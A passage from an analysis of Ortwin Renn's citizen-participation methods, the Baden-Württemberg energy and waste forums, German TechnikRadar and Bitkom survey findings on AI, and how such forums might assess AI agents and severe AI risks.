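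The citizens' contribution depended on the subject. On household energy and passenger transport, which they knew from daily life, nearly all the groups set their own figures one by one. On industry and small businesses, every group adopted one of the experts' estimates, often because the members did not feel competent to do otherwise. That was sensible, but their approval of those figures adds little to the experts' own judgment.

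Renn sees the purpose of such events as "more clarity, not necessarily agreement". He thinks critics who call them talking shops misunderstand this, though he concedes that many real discussions deserve the name. Participants often reach what he calls a consensus about their dissent. They have cleared up misunderstandings and factual errors, and they all know why one side supports a measure and the other opposes it, so only differences in values remain.

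The split over nuclear power may have been a dissent of this kind, but nobody can be sure, because the Academy did not compare what participants knew and thought before and after the forum. It decided against such a study for the energy and genetic engineering forums because it wanted to treat people as advisers, not research subjects. The moderators had the impression that the participants' judgement improved, and Wienhöfer and colleagues regret that they cannot prove it. They also report that some participants, especially older ones, found the large amount of information exhausting, and that many wanted fewer topics and more time for discussion.

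The forums' effect on policy is even less clear. No pending energy decision depended on their advice. Wienhöfer and colleagues, who wrote in December 1996 before the full analysis was complete, name no decision that the forums changed. They say that forums without a link to a concrete decision need additional ways to bring their reports into politics.

### A case with a decision to make

There was such a link in the North Black Forest. From 2005, local authorities would have to treat household waste before putting it in a landfill. Three rural districts and the city of Pforzheim planned to do this together, and from 1994 to 1996 the Academy organised a cooperative discourse for them.

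Sixteen groups, including farmers, retailers, environmentalists and citizens' initiatives, first considered how much waste to expect. They agreed on a forecast almost 20% below the engineering firm's and on a common value tree, but not on a technology. Most wanted mechanical and biological treatment, although they knew that federal rules effectively required thermal treatment, such as incineration. Three groups voted for a central thermal plant.

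In April 1995 the authorities chose a combination of the two, with mechanical-biological plants in several places and one central thermal plant. Many of the groups that had opposed thermal treatment left the mediation. They had received the clear account of the disagreement that Renn promises, but they still did not accept the outcome.

The search for sites went better. The engineering firm had reduced more than 250 possible sites to eleven, and the Academy invited 5,440 people who lived near them. The 198 who came formed ten forums, which met on six or seven evenings, visited plants and sites, and attended a weekend workshop. They built a value tree, weighted the criteria and ranked the sites, much as in the invented example. Nine forums agreed on a recommendation and one on a joint declaration. Participants were willing to recommend even the site in their own community.

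This agreement is remarkable, given how many people in the 1998 survey opposed a waste incinerator near their home. It suggests that people will consider a burden for their own town if they can compare it with the alternatives and have a say in the criteria. But the participants had volunteered for many evenings of work, and they could not reopen the decision to build a thermal plant. Their agreement shows that they found the choice of site fair, but it is little evidence of whether the region wanted the plant. The district councils had not yet decided on the sites when Wienhöfer and colleagues reported.

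The authorities listened to the round table and then overruled its majority on thermal treatment. This fits poorly with the criticism that participation is a sign of weak political leadership. It gives more support to the opposite complaint, that citizens have little say in the final decision. Wienhöfer and colleagues point out that councils have adopted recommendations from a number of other planning cells, but in 1996 they knew of no study of how much influence planning cell reports generally have.

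Later evaluations have been favourable, but they do not show whether citizens' advice influences policy. Baden-Württemberg began to expand citizens' participation in 2011. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Christian Democrats, reports that outside evaluators encouraged the state to go further. Participants knew from the start that they could only give advice, and they considered the processes a success regardless of how much of their advice politicians put into practice. Their satisfaction is a reason to think that the discussions were fair and worthwhile, but it does not show that their advice influenced policy, since they were satisfied either way.

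The state parliament has since used the method. According to the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Bürgergutachten*, 48 randomly chosen residents met seven times in 2022 and 2023 to discuss how to prepare society for crises. They worked for a parliamentary commission of inquiry on the same subject, so unlike the energy forums, they had a political body to report to from the beginning.

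## Applying the surveys and methods to artificial intelligence

Renn's evidence about AI comes from the TechnikRadar surveys, which record opinions people give without discussing them first. ZIRIUS and DIALOGIK do not appear to have run a citizens' forum or a group Delphi on AI, so readers can only infer from other cases whether the Stuttgart procedures suit it.

### How TechnikRadar works

The engineering academy acatech started TechnikRadar in 2017 with the Körber-Stiftung, a foundation in Hamburg, and ZIRIUS, which remained a partner up to the 2024 edition. According to ZIRIUS, the survey has a fixed set of questions, which allows comparisons over time, and a main topic that changes. acatech's *TechnikRadar 2024* (2024) compares the first four waves, from 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2022. A polling firm telephoned about 2,000 people for each wave, and the response rate was just over 15%.

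Renn and Mike Schäfer of the University of Zurich led the 2025 and 2026 editions together. The polling firm forsa now does the interviews online, with randomly selected German speakers aged 16 and over. It surveyed 2,003 people in February and March 2025 and 2,009 in 2026.

acatech's *TechnikRadar 2025* reports that switching from telephone to online interviews had no recognisable effect on the results. Its evidence is that answers to the general questions stayed much the same. This is weak evidence, because a real change of opinion and an effect of the new method could have cancelled each other out. Answers to at least one question also seem to have changed. In the telephone waves, average agreement that citizens should have more say over controversial technologies was around 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. In the first online wave, 45% agreed and 18% disagreed, which is hard to reconcile with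 an average of 7. Comparing 2025 with 2026 is safer, because forsa used the same method both times.

### What the surveys found about AI

The 2025 edition focused on digitalisation and AI. acatech's *Germans support new technologies and discover the benefits of AI* (2025) gives the shares of respondents who found three uses of AI useful and risky.

| Use of AI | Useful | Risky |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnostics | 66% | 34% |
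| Producing content | 52% | 44% |
| Agents that act on their own | 38% | 34% |

These are separate ratings, so one person could find the same use both useful and risky. Both figures for agents are low. According to acatech, this is because people could not yet try many of these systems in daily life, whereas they can easily imagine benefiting from a better diagnosis. This fits Renn's argument about the genetically modified tomato, that people object most where they see the least benefit.

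About three in five respondents rejected the use of AI to control autonomous weapons, whichever party they voted for. Answers to some other questions differed widely by age. Among people over 65, 54% worried that humans would lose importance and be displaced by AI in many areas of life, compared with 23% of those aged 16 to 34. When forsa asked specifically about jobs, 43% of all respondents saw AI as a threat to employment and 21% did not. Young people were more likely to think digitalisation could cause mental illness, at 47% compared with 28% of the over-65s.

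Some of the best-known figures cover only the 1,063 people, a little over half the sample, who had used generative AI (the kind that produces text or images). Of these users, 65% were fascinated by what the technology could do, 50% said it had saved them work, and 45% said its results were only partly correct. 90% of them also wanted labels on AI-made content, although acatech's press release attributes this figure to "respondents" in general. People who don't use AI may well want labels too, but the figure doesn't cover them.

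acatech's *TechnikRadar 2026* (2026) has average ratings from 0 to 10. AI in medicine and care scored 6.4 for usefulness and 5.0 for risk. Private use of AI scored 4.9 and 6.2, which puts it next to genetically modified crops (4.1 and 6.7) at the bottom of the list. It would be a mistake to conclude that Germans dislike chatbots almost as much as modified maize. forsa had asked how useful each measure was for solving the problems of society, and hardly anyone uses a chatbot at home for that.

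In their introduction to the 2026 results, Renn and Schäfer write that Germans accept AI as a tool "but not as a decision-making authority". In the survey, 39% used AI tools without hesitation and 38% turned to AI for advice. Only 15% had no problem with AI making decisions for them, and 6% thought it made better decisions than they did. "Accept" overstates the result, since 39% is a minority, but the gap between using AI and letting it decide is large. The reason seems to be a wish to stay in control, as 48% were afraid of losing control over their own decisions, compared with 62% in a similar British study. Because these questions were mainly about handing over one's own decisions, they are a poor guide to what people think when a bank or a public office uses AI to decide about them.

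In November 2026 Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, published a more alarming survey. According to Bitkom's *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026), 92% want an emergency off switch for all AI systems and almost half fear that AI could wipe out humanity. IT Finanzmagazin's *Not-Aus-Schalter für alle KI-Systeme?* (2026) reports that Bitkom's research company questioned 1,006 people. The fear of extinction, which referred to an AI acting on its own, was most common among people aged 65 and over (61%) and less common among those aged 16 to 29 (34%). Stricter rules for especially powerful AI had the support of 85%. Yet 56% saw AI as more of an opportunity than a risk for humanity, so at least one respondent in twenty held both that view and the fear of extinction.

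Bitkom represents companies that sell AI, so it had little reason to exaggerate the fear and more reason to stress the 56%. Its president, Ralf Wintergerst, described the results as a call to action but blamed the loss of trust partly on "theoretical alarmism", along with a series of security incidents. In *Not-Aus für KI*, published in *manage it*, he also welcomes the government's new AI safety institute. The 92% probably means less than it seems to, because respondents could support an off switch without giving anything up. The figure doesn't show how many would still want one if using it shut down their hospital's software. Zwick and Renn's question about political goals had the same weakness in 1998.

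Neither TechnikRadar booklet reports a question about extinction or an off switch. Renn's survey treats loss of control mainly as something that happens to an individual, while Bitkom's treats it as a danger to everyone. An assessment based only on TechnikRadar could miss a fear that half the population reports. Other signs suggest that this fear affects what people want from politicians. *Große Mehrheit für Pause in der KI-Entwicklung* (2026), a news agency report, describes a poll in which a large majority of Germans supported slowing AI development.

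### AI in the three areas of technology

Applying Renn's three areas of technology to AI is an inference, but not a difficult one, because AI belongs in all of them.

| Area | Example | How people can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday products | A chatbot on a private phone | They don't use it |
| Technology at work | An assistant introduced by an employer | They avoid it, or object through their staff representatives |
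| External technology | An authority's system for checking benefit claims, a data centre, an autonomous weapon | They protest, go to court or vote |

In 2025, 45% of respondents used generative AI privately and 37% used it for work. By Renn's definition, this use counts as acceptance regardless of what the users think of AI. But this acceptance does not carry over to external technology. Someone who likes asking a chatbot for recipes may still go to court over a refused benefit, and fraudsters can use AI to imitate a relative's voice in calls to people who have never used a chatbot. In the 2026 survey, people rated cyberattacks on citizens and AI-based fraud as the greatest threat to Germany's security (8.3 out of 10).

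Agents make these areas harder to separate. An agent that pays bills is a consumer product, but it also deals with other people on the customer's behalf. IT Finanzmagazin reports a study by the consultancy Sopra Steria in which 94% of bank customers in Europe wanted to approve every transaction before an agent carried it out. If banks respect this wish, customers keep the kind of control that makes a risk easier to accept. People affected by an agent that a firm or public office runs do not have this control.

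### The demand for a say

In 2025, 45% of respondents wanted citizens to have more say over controversial technologies and 18% did not. Among voters of the far-right AfD and the left-populist BSW, 65% wanted more say for citizens. Of all respondents, 48% trusted scientists and other specialists with such decisions, and only 9% thought the government told them enough about the consequences of technology. Renn concluded that academies and scientific organisations should put more into science communication and work for "fact-based, fair, and ethically reflective participation formats". He was referring to controversial technologies in general, not specifically to AI.

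A year later, support for giving citizens more say had risen to 55%, while support for leaving decisions mainly to scientists and experts had fallen to 38%. Only 9% wanted technology companies to decide. The increased support for a say contrasts with the decline up to 2022 reported in the 2024 edition, which had raised the question of whether people were becoming resigned.

The figures support Renn's call for participation more than the kind of participation he has in mind. The German question is whether citizens should be allowed to *mitentscheiden* (share in the decision), but a citizens' forum only gives advice. Many of the 70% of AfD supporters who agreed in 2026 may want a referendum, and they might regard a forum run by an academy as another event not meant for them. AfD supporters are also hard to reach. Only 5% of them find the federal government credible on security, and they have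 little trust in any other source. The Academy's forums had few conservatives and non-voters even after random selection. To include these groups, an organiser would have to invite them repeatedly and get politicians to promise a public response to the recommendations.

### Applications so far

ZIRIUS came closest to assessing AI in this way with its TechnikRadar work on digital medicine. It planned interviews with interest groups for four case studies, which led to the 2021 edition, and the 2022 edition included an online survey of physicians. Neither the interviews nor the survey was a discussion in which the groups had to answer one another.

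Researchers in Munich have tried out ideas from risk governance, the field in which Renn is best known internationally. For *Investigating accountability for Artificial Intelligence through risk governance*, Hohma, Boch and colleagues (2023) held workshops with AI practitioners from universities and companies to find out whether existing ways of managing risk could help settle who is accountable for the consequences of an AI system. From the discussions they derived five qualities that a method for managing AI risks should have: balance, extendability, representation, transparency and long-term orientation. The practitioners also wanted clearer definitions of risk and accountability. The study is useful as a list of what practitioners find difficult, but in the Academy's terms it was a discussion among experts, without the citizens who have to live with the systems' decisions.

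### An invented example: an AI agent in a public office

A district office decides on 10,000 applications for housing benefit a year. Applicants wait six weeks, and clerks get 1% of the decisions wrong, which makes 100 errors. The office is considering an AI agent and has four options:

- It hires more clerks and does without the agent.
- The agent only collects missing documents.
- The agent drafts every decision, and a clerk checks and signs it.
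- The agent approves clear cases by itself and passes all the others to a clerk.

The office could begin with the *reflection* discussion. A welfare association, the tenants' association, the staff council, the data protection officer and the district treasurer say what matters to them: correct decisions, short waits, privacy, low costs, good jobs and a person to talk to. They may also change the options, for instance by giving every applicant the right to ask for a clerk.

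In the *knowledge* discussion, experts estimate how each option would perform. Suppose they agree that 3% of the agent's drafts would be wrong, or 300 a year. The performance of the third option then depends on how many of these errors the clerks notice. In a group Delphi, three groups estimate 80%, which would leave 60 errors. A fourth estimates 40%, which would leave 180, arguing that clerks stop reading closely after seeing hundreds of correct drafts. Clerks make 100 errors a year today, so they would have to catch at least two thirds of the agent's errors to avoid an increase. The office can test this cheaply by hiding mistakes in a few hundred drafts and counting how many the clerks find.

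The *design* discussion brings in randomly chosen residents, clerks and people who have applied for the benefit. They decide how much a shorter wait is worth. Some may make it a fixed condition that a human reads every refusal before it is sent. They might recommend the third option if the clerks pass the test, applicants can reach a person by phone and the office stops using the agent if errors rise above 100 a year. They could also ask who is responsible when a clerk signs a wrong draft, the kind of question the practitioners in Munich wanted somebody to settle.

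### How well the methods fit

AI systems can change faster than people can discuss them. The Academy's energy project took three years to reach citizens, and its waste discourse lasted two years. In that time, a supplier could replace the model behind the housing-benefit agent more than once, and the experts' estimates would then describe a system no longer in use.

The best reply is that citizens should set conditions and let others check each version. A limit of 100 errors a year still makes sense after an update, and the office can repeat the test with hidden mistakes within a few days. General attitudes to technology have also changed little since 2017, which suggests that the values behind such conditions last longer than a software version. But the conditions cover only changes that somebody foresaw. If an update lets the agent request data from an applicant's bank, for example, the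 office has to call the citizens back. Any agreement should therefore specify which new abilities would require another discussion.

Another difficulty is that the companies developing the most powerful models are mostly in the United States and China. The Academy could invite a local engineering firm to a round table, but a forum in Stuttgart has no authority over how those companies train their models.

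A regional forum can still address local questions about AI that is developed elsewhere. Districts, schools, hospitals and police forces decide which systems they buy and on what terms, and suppliers have to meet those terms to win the contract. The energy forums were in a similar position, since Baden-Württemberg does not control the world's carmakers or oil producers but could still discuss what to do within the state. This argument covers the housing-benefit agent well, but not the danger that worries half of Bitkom's respondents, because no local purchasing rule can prevent a catastrophe that starts in a laboratory elsewhere. Wintergerst makes the same point about borders when he calls for international cooperation. For such risks, a regional forum could only advise a government that negotiates with others, so it would be better to hold the forum at the federal or European level.

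Experts also disagree much more deeply about severe risks from AI than about insulation or waste. Some think advanced AI could cause human extinction, while others regard this as speculation. A group Delphi works best when estimates differ because of an assumption that the participants can find and examine. For severe AI risks, there are no past cases to count, and the experts may not agree on what qualifies as evidence. The Delphi could therefore produce estimates ranging from almost zero to very high, and the width of that range would depend mainly on whom the organisers had invited.

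Such a range is still useful if the report gives the reasons for each end of it. Citizens can judge some precautions without knowing which experts are right. Independent tests of powerful models, for example, might be a small burden compared with even a small chance of disaster, so people who disagree about the danger could still support them. A long halt to development is harder to judge because it would delay medical uses that most Germans value, and whether it is worthwhile depends heavily on which experts are right. Lay people cannot settle that question. In the energy forums, participants could rely on the experts' figures, but with AI they would have to choose between experts.

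The organisers of a forum on AI would at least have to put the question of extinction on the agenda. Otherwise the forum could easily follow the example of the Academy's forums on genetic engineering and spend four days on labels and data protection. Participants would notice the omission, because 49% of the public are afraid of extinction.
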